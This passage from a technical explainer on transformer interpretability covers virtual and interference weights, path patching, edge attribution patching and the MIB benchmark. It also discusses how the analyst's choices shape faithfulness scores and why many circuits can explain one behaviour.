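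The researchers checked how well each measure ranked the 36 heads with known roles ahead of the other 108. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score averaged 0.265, where 1 is perfect. A random order should score about 0.25, since a quarter of the heads have known roles, so the composition score did barely better than guessing. The test is somewhat unfair to both measures, though, because it mostly measures how well they find heads involved in the Mary-and-John task, and a strong link between two unlabelled heads might be real but not yet studied.

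The projection kernel also misses known links. The links from the duplicate-token and induction heads to the inhibition head's keys are not even among the top 30 of their type. The diagram leaves out MLPs as well.

It is hard to infer a head's function from its place in a wiring diagram. For example, head 7 of layer 4 is the most connected head in the projection-kernel diagram. It reads directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read. In a brain, a neuron with that pattern of connections might be an important relay, but Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this head mostly attends to its own position. The residual stream already carries information from each position to later layers, so it isn't clear what the head adds by copying information within the same position.

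### Why a large weight can be useless

All these scores assume that strong alignment serves a purpose, but it may not in a model with far more connections than parameters. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) describes interference weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general, rather than its behaviour on a single example. Olah, Turner and Conerly's team began studying graphs of individual prompts mainly to avoid these weights. It had seen that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connected were never active together. The team suspected interference but couldn't demonstrate it.

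Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a model small enough that they could check its virtual weights directly. It has one layer, 256 stream dimensions, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no layer normalisation, so every direct effect is an exact product of weight matrices. They described the MLP with 4,096 learned features that approximate what it does, rather than with its individual neurons. They then computed every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and the scores for the next token, about 331 million in total.

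The direct connections from input tokens to output scores show where the extra weights come from. There are almost 17 million of these connections, one for each pairing of the 4,096 possible inputs with the 4,096 possible outputs. The model stores only a 256-number embedding and a 256-number output vector for each token, about 2.1 million numbers in total, so training can't set the 17 million weights independently.

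In one of the researchers' examples, the model has to predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data, so whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because other contributions offset this weight. Of the three routes to the output, the direct route scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest combined score because it is the only token that all three score fairly high.

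### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues separate how much a weight changes the model's predictions from whether the change improves them. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the predicted probabilities would shift if it were gone. For a direct weight from an input token to an output score, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of (s² × p × (1 − p))

Here w is the virtual weight, s is 1 when the input token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the model gives to the output token. The average is over about 537 million tokens of text. A large w has little effect if p is close to zero. For example, p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.0001, so the same weight is 2,500 times as effective in the first case. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is ineffective because other contributions keep "utions" unlikely.

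A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove that weight. A negative value means the model predicts better without it. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether the average is positive or negative. The researchers used a billion tokens to measure helpfulness for random samples of weights.

Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top of the list, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the leading tokens. "E" moves up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

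But a weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. One learned feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of Chinese punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness hardly changes the order. Another feature responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves those weights down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

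In a sample of 1,111 weights from across the model, the most effective ones were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mixture of helpful and harmful. In a larger sample of 7,765 weights, total helpfulness was about 13 times total harm. Interference therefore seems to harm the model fairly little, and it is a bigger problem for anyone trying to read the weights.

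### Removing the weights that do nothing

If most virtual weights are interference, deleting them might leave a readable wiring diagram. Turner and colleagues deleted weights starting with the least effective. The loss was roughly 3.4 nats before any deletions. Removing 70% of the weights raised it by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every stage.

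But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights, in a model with 2.9 million parameters. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, close to the original parameter count, the model's predictions were much worse. A better way of ranking weights probably wouldn't help much, because 47.6% of the larger sample had positive average helpfulness. Some of those values are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but excluding them still leaves tens of per cent of all weights.

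The result looks less discouraging if we accept losing some useful weights. In the sample, the top 2.4% of weights contribute 90% of the total helpfulness, and the top 13.6% contribute 99%. Keeping 2% would give a description about twice the size of the model, which might be worth having if every weight in it were easy to interpret. However, these percentages come from removing weights one at a time, and removing several together can have effects that removing any one of them does not.

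Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in this basis of tokens, positions and features. The same computation could be sparse in another basis. For instance, if the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, one link between two groups might replace thousands of links between individual tokens. Turner and colleagues suspect that finding such a basis will help more than improving the measure of effectiveness. This is plausible, but nobody has found one even for this tiny model. Synaptic wiring is already sparse when described in terms of individual neurons, so neuroscientists know which units to use.

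### When a large weight is evidence of a working connection

A large weight between two units that are active together may have no net effect, because another route can cancel it. One feature in the tiny model responds to line breaks in computer code, and its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. But position also reaches the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, and the two contributions add up to almost a constant. Someone reading only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature depends on where a token is in the text.

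Understanding the feature requires considering both routes. Attention supplies evidence that the text is code, both at line breaks and at other whitespace. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens raise the amount of evidence required to activate the feature, so in practice it responds strongly only to line breaks. The weight from the line-break token is small, so ranking by size placed it far down the list. Ranking by effectiveness put both it and the negative weights at the top.

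A large weight is therefore good evidence of a working connection if its source is active when the receiving component's response is not already settled, no other route offsets it, and removing it makes the model perform worse. The weights alone can't establish any of these conditions. They are still useful for finding possible connections, especially when a link stands out from others of its kind, as the links from the previous-token head to the induction heads do.

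Wang's experiments support the diagram's groups of links more strongly than its individual links. He ranked neurons by how strongly they align with the five induction heads of GPT-2 small, then froze the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of the model's neurons. This removed 19.5% of the copying improvement, while freezing matched random neurons removed 0.1%. Freezing only the top 100 removed less than 1%. The ranking evidently contains information about copying, but freezing a neuron or head blocks its signal to every component that reads it. None of the experiments cut a single link while leaving the sending component's other links intact, so they can't show that any particular link in the diagram carries a signal.

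## How path patching isolates one sender and one receiver

Path patching tests a single link in a transformer by changing only what one component receives from another. This works because the residual stream is a sum, so researchers can replace the sender's term in one receiver's input while every other component still gets the original.

### Replacing one term for one reader

In the toy stream, writer A adds (2, 0) and writer B adds (0, 3), so reader X receives 2 and reader Y receives 5. Suppose A writes (0, 0) on a different input. The run on the original input is the reference run, and the run that supplies replacement values is the contrast run.

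The simplest experiment, activation patching, repeats the reference run with A's output set to its contrast value. The stream becomes (0, 3), so X's input falls from 2 to 0 and Y's from 5 to 3. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be X, Y or both. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) explain in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that they use path patching instead because altering a component's output affects everything downstream of it.

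Path patching edits only the copy of the stream that Y reads. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) describe the edit with a formula that works for any writer and reader:

patched input = reference input − writer's reference output + writer's contrast output

For A and Y, this gives (2, 3) − (2, 0) + (0, 0) = (0, 3), so Y receives 3. X still reads (2, 3) and receives 2.

| Run | X receives | Y receives |
|---|---|---|
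| Reference run | 2 | 5 |
| A replaced for every reader | 0 | 3 |
| A replaced for Y only | 2 | 3 |

Silencing a neuron in a brain is like the second row, because it removes the neuron's signal to every cell it synapses onto.

### The algorithm

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences. Their contrast input is the same sentence with three unrelated names in place of the originals. It has the same grammar, but no name occurs twice, so there is no longer a right answer. To test whether one head affects another head's query, they run the model four times:

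1. Run the contrast sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run the reference sentence and store the output of every head.
3. Run the reference sentence again with the sender fixed at its contrast output and all the other heads fixed at their reference outputs. Record the query that the receiver would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Run the reference sentence once more with no heads fixed, but give the receiver the recorded query. Everything after the receiver responds as usual.

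Fixing the other heads in step 3 stops the sender's change from reaching the receiver through them. The researchers then compare the outputs of steps 2 and 4 using the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This difference averages 3.56 without patching. If patching a link shrinks it, the link was helping the model. They average each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

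Step 3 doesn't freeze the MLPs, so the sender can still influence the receiver through any MLP between them. An arrow between two heads in the Mary-and-John circuit can therefore represent several routes. Dunefsky and Cohan's formula is stricter because it changes only the sender's own output.

Researchers can also measure the effect of a patch at the receiver. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. It measures how far patching a sender moves the receiver's output and reports eleven links, the strongest from a single head in the first layer. A measurement at the receiver shows that the receiver responds to the sender, but the response might not affect the model's answer.

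### Direct and indirect effects

A head has a direct effect on the output if what it writes reaches the final matrix without passing through another head. It has an indirect effect if it changes what later heads do. Researchers measure the direct effect by path patching with the final residual stream as the receiver.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit in GPT-2 small backwards, from the output towards the input. They first measured each head's direct effect on the output and found only a few large effects, all from heads in the last layers. Three of these heads, the name movers, increased the right name's lead, and two reduced it. The inhibition heads did not have large direct effects because they work by changing where the name movers attend. To find them, the researchers made the name movers' queries the receivers and tested every earlier head as a sender. They then searched for heads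 that feed the inhibition heads' values and found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Finally, they searched for heads that feed the induction heads' keys and found two previous-token heads.

A head can have a large direct effect without being necessary. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Most of these backup heads had contributed little before the removal.

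"Indirect effect" also has a broader meaning, from causal inference. It is the part of the input's effect on the output that passes through a given component, by any route. In this sense even a name mover has an indirect effect, because the sentence influences the answer through it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term this way.

### Giving every path its own input

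A path is a chain of edges from an input to an output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single links to any set of paths. The difficulty is that paths share components. Take a model with two layers, f₀ and f₁, which each add their output to the stream:

output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x reaches the output by four paths: directly, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, and through f₀ and then f₁. Replacing the output of f₀ would change two of these paths at once.

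Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this with a step they call "treeify". Whenever a component has more than one reader, they copy it, along with everything that feeds it, so that each reader has its own copy. Repeating this back to the input gives a tree with one copy of the input for each path:

output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

If all four copies have the same value, the output is unchanged. To patch only the path through both layers, researchers set x₃ to the contrast input and leave the other three at the reference input.

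For example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the reference input is 1 and the contrast input is 0. The reference output is 1 + 2 + 3² = 12. Patching only the path through both layers gives 1 + 2 + 1² = 4. Replacing the output of f₀ in both the input to f₁ and the final sum gives 1 + 0 + 1² = 2, which mixes the effects of two paths.

The result is a version of the path-specific effect, defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl as the effect of changing an input along chosen paths while keeping its old value along all the others. Pearl defined it for models whose outcome is a probability distribution. The computation that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patch is deterministic, so the effect for each pair of inputs is a definite value.

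Treeifying can take a lot of computation because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reduce the computation by using the same contrast input for every patched path, so that their software can reuse repeated calculations. Dunefsky and Cohan patch a single path without building the tree. They patch the first edge, run the second component on its patched input, and use the result as that component's contrast output when they patch the next edge. They repeat this until they reach the end of the path.

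### Testing the standard account of induction heads

Wang and colleagues patched a link that might matter and looked for a large effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead listed the paths that were important according to an explanation, fed the contrast input to all the others, and checked how much the model's loss changed.

They used this test on induction heads in a model with two layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. An explanation scores 0% if it does no better than assuming that the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% if the loss stays the same on every example.

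In the standard account, an induction head's key comes from a previous-token head, while its query and value come straight from the embeddings. This scored only 28.2%. Looking at what was missing, the researchers added paths in three stages:

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Tokens can also reach the induction heads through first-layer heads at the same position | 48.6% |
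| The heads can also match several recent tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| One head can also copy earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them | 73.5% |

The standard mechanism exists, but on ordinary text it accounts for less than a third of what these two heads contribute, at least by this strict measure. A diagram with one arrow into each of the key, query and value would leave out most of the relevant information flow.

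### How few edges make so many paths

A small number of edges can form an enormous number of paths. If researchers freeze the attention patterns, each path through the heads is a fixed linear map. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, which makes 13 options. This gives 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, routes from the embedding to the output scores. The count leaves out the MLPs and treats routes through different token positions as the same.

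All these routes are made up of only 9,793 edges: 9,504 between heads in different layers, 144 from the embedding to a head, 144 from a head to the output, and one directly from the embedding to the output.

A circuit that lists only edges doesn't specify which paths the model uses. Suppose heads P and Q both feed head M, and M feeds heads R and S. These four edges allow four paths. But M might pass on P's information in a direction that only R reads, and Q's information in a direction that only S reads. Then only two of the paths carry information, but the list of edges is the same as if all four did. A neuron that sends the same pulses down every branch of its axon can't separate information for different receivers in this way, so a list of edges may leave out less about a circuit of neurons than about a circuit of attention heads.

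Adding up the effects of many paths can also hide large effects that cancel each other. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) score each path separately. They multiply the gradients along the path and add up the products as the input moves from a blank baseline to the real input. Each gradient measures how strongly a unit responds to a small change in the one before it. The scores of all the paths add up exactly to the change in the output between the baseline and the real input.

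They applied this to networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one network, a neuron in the first hidden layer was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". The neuron has 16,384 paths to that score, and their positive and negative effects were about as large as for digits where it had a strong net effect, but on images of a 3 they cancelled out. A single score for the whole neuron would not have shown these effects.

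Liu and colleagues also found a way to search for the strongest paths without checking them all, and it worked on a laptop for a network with about 10²⁸ paths. But the digit networks are plain stacks of fully connected layers, and the search might not work as well on a large transformer. They used the same scores to study how excitation and inhibition interact in a model of the mouse retina. The scores match the results of path patching in a linear network, but in a nonlinear one the effect of patching a path depends on which other paths are already patched.

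### The Mary-and-John circuit

Most of the circuit's 26 heads matter only at certain token positions, and the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. To measure its faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on contrast sentences. The correct name's lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

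This figure is better evidence for the choice of heads than for the connections drawn between them, because the test kept all the MLPs and every connection among the 26 heads.

A circuit can also be faithful without including everything the model uses. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's lead. To look for missing parts, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting leads. The leads were similar when the researchers removed random heads or a whole group, such as the name movers. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, the leads differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the model's original lead. The circuit is therefore missing some part of the model's mechanism.

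Two kinds of sentence can use the same heads but different edges, so a list of heads would not distinguish them. If the story mentions Mary a second time before John gives her the drink, both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used path patching on sentences that repeat the right name. The model reused all the heads and paths of the original circuit and added ten edges associated with the repeated name. Some of these edges lead to the inhibition heads, which then suppress the right answer too.

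### The greater-than circuit

Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They measured the total probability of valid years minus the total probability of invalid ones. This difference averaged 81.7%. In their contrast sentences, the war starts in a year ending in 01, so nearly any ending is valid.

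The researchers worked back from the output and found that the MLPs in the last four layers had the largest direct effects. To find what feeds the MLP in the second-to-last layer, they had to patch two paths at once, because that MLP affects the output both directly and through the last MLP. The resulting circuit has four MLPs and seven attention heads. The heads attend to the starting year and copy it to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs use it to raise the probability of later years.

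Their final test checked edges as well as components by giving the contrast input to the whole model except along the circuit's own paths. Each MLP in the circuit therefore received reference values from other members of the circuit and contrast values from everything else. The measure fell only to 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they instead gave the contrast input to the circuit and the reference input to the rest, it fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model now favoured invalid years.

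The main version of the circuit begins with the seven heads and takes their inputs as given, so it doesn't go back to the model's input. Within those limits, the test supports the circuit's arrows more directly than the test for the Mary-and-John circuit does.

### Automated searches for edges

In both studies, people decided at each step which receivers to examine next. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated this in 2023 with ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It works backwards through the graph, replaces what each edge carries with its contrast value, and removes the edge permanently if the output hardly changes. On the greater-than task it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which people had already found by hand. (The total is higher than 9,793 because it includes MLPs and counts a head's query, key and value inputs separately.)

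Testing edges one at a time is slow. As *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out, every edge needs its own run of the model, and larger models have both more edges and slower runs. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the edges from just a few runs:

estimated effect = (writer's contrast output − writer's reference output) · gradient

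The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes with each number in the reader's input, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the output in the toy model is the square of what Y receives. At Y's reference value of 5, the gradient is (10, 10). A's output changes by (−2, 0), so the estimated effect is −20. The true effect is 3² − 5² = −16. The estimate is too large because it applies the starting rate to the whole change.

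A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the toy model, each number in the gradient falls from 10 to 6 as Y's input falls from 5 to 3. The average is 8, which gives the correct answer of −16. *EAP-GP* (2025) notes that the standard version takes these points along a straight line. A common variant, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the model's input embeddings in steps from one input to the other.

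A third approach learns the whole circuit at once. It gives every edge an adjustable weight and trains the weights to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. New methods still often use the two original tasks as tests. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, uses both to compare its results with earlier work.

### Which methods do best on benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare such methods on equal terms. It covers the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in four models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of several sizes, starting with 0.1% of the edges, and gives everything outside the circuit its contrast value. It then calculates

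faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is the average gap between the scores of the right answer and the contrast answer. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1. The score can go above 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

MIB summarises the results with two averages across circuit sizes. The average distance of faithfulness from 1 is best for judging whether a circuit explains what the model does, including its mistakes. The average faithfulness rewards finding the parts that help.

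*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on this benchmark. One team, Nikankin and colleagues, started from integrated-gradient scores but chose edges more carefully, for instance by discarding those with unstable scores. Another, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths. The table gives the distance from 1 for some methods, so lower is better.

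| Method | Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | Mary-and-John, Qwen 2.5 | Mary-and-John, Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice on colours, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Testing each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
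| Brunello and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.57 | not run | not run |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average by both measures among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. In the competition, Nikankin and colleagues had especially good results for distance from 1, though they did much worse than simpler methods on one task in Llama. The best entry for average faithfulness combined three kinds of edge attribution patching with learned edge weights. It scored 2.43 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. But its creators submitted results only for the two smallest models, and only three teams entered this part of the competition. EAP-IG-inputs therefore still seems the safest default, since it needs little compute and has done well across many combinations of task and model.

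In Qwen, testing each edge exactly did far worse than estimating its effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact testing is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. Exact testing also did badly on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. It ranked a true edge above a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 81% for the best method and 50% for chance.

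The method that scores whole paths did as well as any on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen it was only a little better than choosing edges at random. The benchmark accepts circuits only as lists of components and edges, so its scores can't reflect the method's ability to distinguish paths that share the same edges.

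## Where path-based circuits depend on the analyst's choices

The residual stream is an exact sum of the outputs that components write to it, but the components that read from it are nonlinear. The effect of cutting one edge can therefore depend on which other edges are still in place, and a diagram with one score per edge can't show this dependence.

### When the effects of edges don't add up

In the toy stream, writer A contributes 2 to reader Y's input and writer B contributes 3, so Y receives 5. How much each message matters depends on what Y does with the total. If Y has a threshold and outputs max(0, input − 4), its output is zero unless it receives both messages. If Y instead has a cap and outputs min(input, 2), either message alone produces the full output of 2.

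| Reader Y | Both messages | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: max(0, input − 4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap: min(input, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With the threshold, cutting either edge lowers Y's output by 1, and so does cutting both. Researchers who score edges one at a time will credit each with Y's whole output, so the scores add up to twice that output. Greedy pruning, the edge-by-edge method that ACDC uses, correctly keeps both edges. But a search that starts with no edges and adds the most helpful one at each step will find nothing, because neither edge helps alone.

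With the cap, cutting either edge alone doesn't change Y's output, but cutting both lowers it by 2. Discarding all the low-scoring edges at once therefore removes Y's whole output. Greedy pruning removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other, because cutting that one would now lower the output by 2. The resulting circuit works, but whether it contains A or B depends only on the order of testing.

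Gradient-based estimates have the same problem. At an input of 5, the capped reader doesn't respond to small changes, so edge attribution patching scores both edges at zero. Averaging the gradient as both messages shrink together to zero gives the correct total of 2. Y changes only over the last two fifths of that path, so A gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and B gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. But these scores don't show that either message alone would have been enough.

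The Mary-and-John circuit behaves somewhat like the capped reader, because backup heads take over when researchers remove the name movers.

### Normalisation and attention

Before each reading, layer normalisation rescales the stream according to its overall size. In a simple version, the model divides the stream by the root mean square of its numbers. For the toy stream (2, 3), the root mean square is 2.55, so reader X, which reads only the first number, receives 2 / 2.55 = 0.78. If B writes nothing, the stream is (2, 0), the root mean square is 1.41, and X receives 2 / 1.41 = 1.41. Removing B nearly doubles X's input, even though the virtual weight from B to X is zero.

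In a real model, one component usually accounts for a small part of the residual stream's size, so cutting one edge shouldn't change the scale much. But testing a whole circuit means cutting thousands of edges at once, which could change the scale a lot.

Researchers can avoid this by freezing the scale at its value in the reference run. X then receives 0.78 with or without B, and the contributions of different writers add up again, but the analysis leaves out B's real influence on X. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead treat normalisation as part of the head that follows it, so the normalisation responds to the patched input.

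Attention is a larger obstacle. A head takes the exponential of each position's match score and divides it by the total, an operation called softmax, so raising one position's share of attention lowers the others'. Suppose three positions, including "Mary" and "John", start with equal scores and get a third of the attention each. A message that raises the score of "Mary" by 3 increases its share to 91%, and a second such message increases it to 99.5%. Removing one of the two messages lowers the share by less than 9 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 66, much as with the capped reader. If "Mary" receives only one such message, a message that raises the score of "John" by 3 cuts Mary's share from 91% to 49% without changing anything at Mary's position.

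Attention can also behave like the threshold reader, because a match score is a product of a query and a key. An induction head needs the current token in its query and a copy of the previous token in its key. Removing either one destroys the match, so an analyst who removes them one at a time will credit each with the whole match.

If researchers freeze the attention patterns, they can add together the effects of different paths through the heads, but they can no longer see why a head attends where it does. The inhibition heads in the Mary-and-John circuit would appear to do almost nothing, because they act on the name movers' attention.

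### Writers that cancel earlier writes

Even when the reader is linear, edge scores can mislead if one component cancels what another wrote. In the toy stream, component C cancels A's 2 by writing −2, so X receives 0. If A writes nothing, C has nothing to cancel and X still receives 0. But if researchers cut only the edge from A to X, C's −2 still arrives and X receives −2. Cutting only the edge from C to X leaves X with 2, and cutting both edges leaves it with 0. Both edges get large scores, though together they have no net effect on X.

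Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found signs of such opposing effects in real circuits. As they removed edges from the Mary-and-John circuit one by one, starting with the least important, faithfulness sometimes rose. They attribute this to complex mechanisms such as the heads that work against the right answer. In both this circuit and the greater-than circuit, replacing the circuit's edges with contrast values changed the model's behaviour more than replacing every edge in the model did. This pattern disappeared when they used zeros as the replacement values.

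### The same circuit under different tests

The choice between contrast values and zeros is one of many that researchers make when they test a circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six, including how large the nodes should be, whether to replace nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that had made all the same choices.

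They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit, whose original score of 87% came from replacing whole heads, although the circuit is defined by its edges.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges outside the circuit instead of heads | Much higher |
| Use values from one contrast sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
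| Average over more contrast sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Replacing edges while keeping the distinction between token positions gave a median score well above 100%. That score is a problem for the circuit because this test matches the original claim best, and a circuit with a larger lead than the full model doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

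The metric, in the last row of the table, matters because the model has only a small lead on some sentences. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found individual sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, and even the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points. So an average of 87% doesn't mean that the circuit reproduces 87% of the model's lead on a typical sentence.

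The choice of metric can also determine whether a component counts as part of the mechanism. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that has to say which of two animals is bigger. Some components may favour common words whatever the question is. If half the prompts ask for the smaller animal, the effects of these components cancel out in the average loss, so the circuit excludes them. If researchers instead average the size of the change on each prompt, ignoring its sign, the circuit includes them. Allowing effects to cancel keeps the circuit focused on comparing animals, but it can also hide large errors in opposite directions.

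The contrast input determines which information a test can detect, because patching has no effect on anything that is the same in both runs. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built by hand to report what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge carries the tokens' positions to an attention head. Replacing the positions with zeros breaks the model, but replacing them with values from a contrast input changes nothing, because they are the same for every input. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit only when the test uses zeros.

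This affected an earlier comparison of automated search methods. Arthur Conmy and colleagues judged three methods against the edges that matter when the replacement values are zeros, although all three methods used contrast values or approximated them. None fully recovered the supposedly correct circuit. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges that matter under contrast values. They also adapted two of the methods to score edges rather than nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

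The size of a circuit also depends on the analyst's threshold for keeping an edge. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. A stricter threshold would have produced a smaller diagram of the same behaviour.

### Large nodes and small nodes

The size of the nodes affects what an analyst can learn about a task from its circuit. Li and Subramani compared circuits made of heads and whole MLPs with circuits made of single MLP neurons, using five models and six tasks, including addition, the Mary-and-John task and science questions. For each task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of nodes on each of 1,000 examples, then built the circuit from the nodes selected in at least half of the examples.

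They measured consistency as the share of each example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed the task's own circuit, then each of the other tasks' circuits, and compared the resulting drops in accuracy. The table shows the results for nodes scored with integrated gradients.

| | Heads and MLPs | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 3.9% |
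| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent across examples, but removing one task's circuit damages performance on another task about as much as removing the other task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are mostly specific to their task, but hardly any of the neurons recur from one example to the next. The Mary-and-John task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy at all.

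The large-node circuits are similar partly because they share so many MLPs. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Removing the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

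Li and Subramani removed nodes, not edges, so their test would miss cases where two tasks use the same MLPs but send different information between them. The test does show that a list of important heads and MLPs gives little information about what is particular to a task.

The scoring method affected which nodes were in a circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different measure of how importance passes back through the layers. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of nodes they share divided by the number that appear in either. When the circuits were made of heads and MLPs, those found by integrated gradients and relevance patching for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while those found by integrated gradients for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

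### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even after the analyst fixes all these choices, more than one circuit may remain. The capped reader has two circuits, one with A and one with B. To find out how common this is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning each neuron a simple logic gate consistent with its activity. Each circuit had 536 such explanations on average, for a total of 45,543.

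Starting from the algorithm didn't solve the problem. The researchers wrote down two different algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps should. They found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

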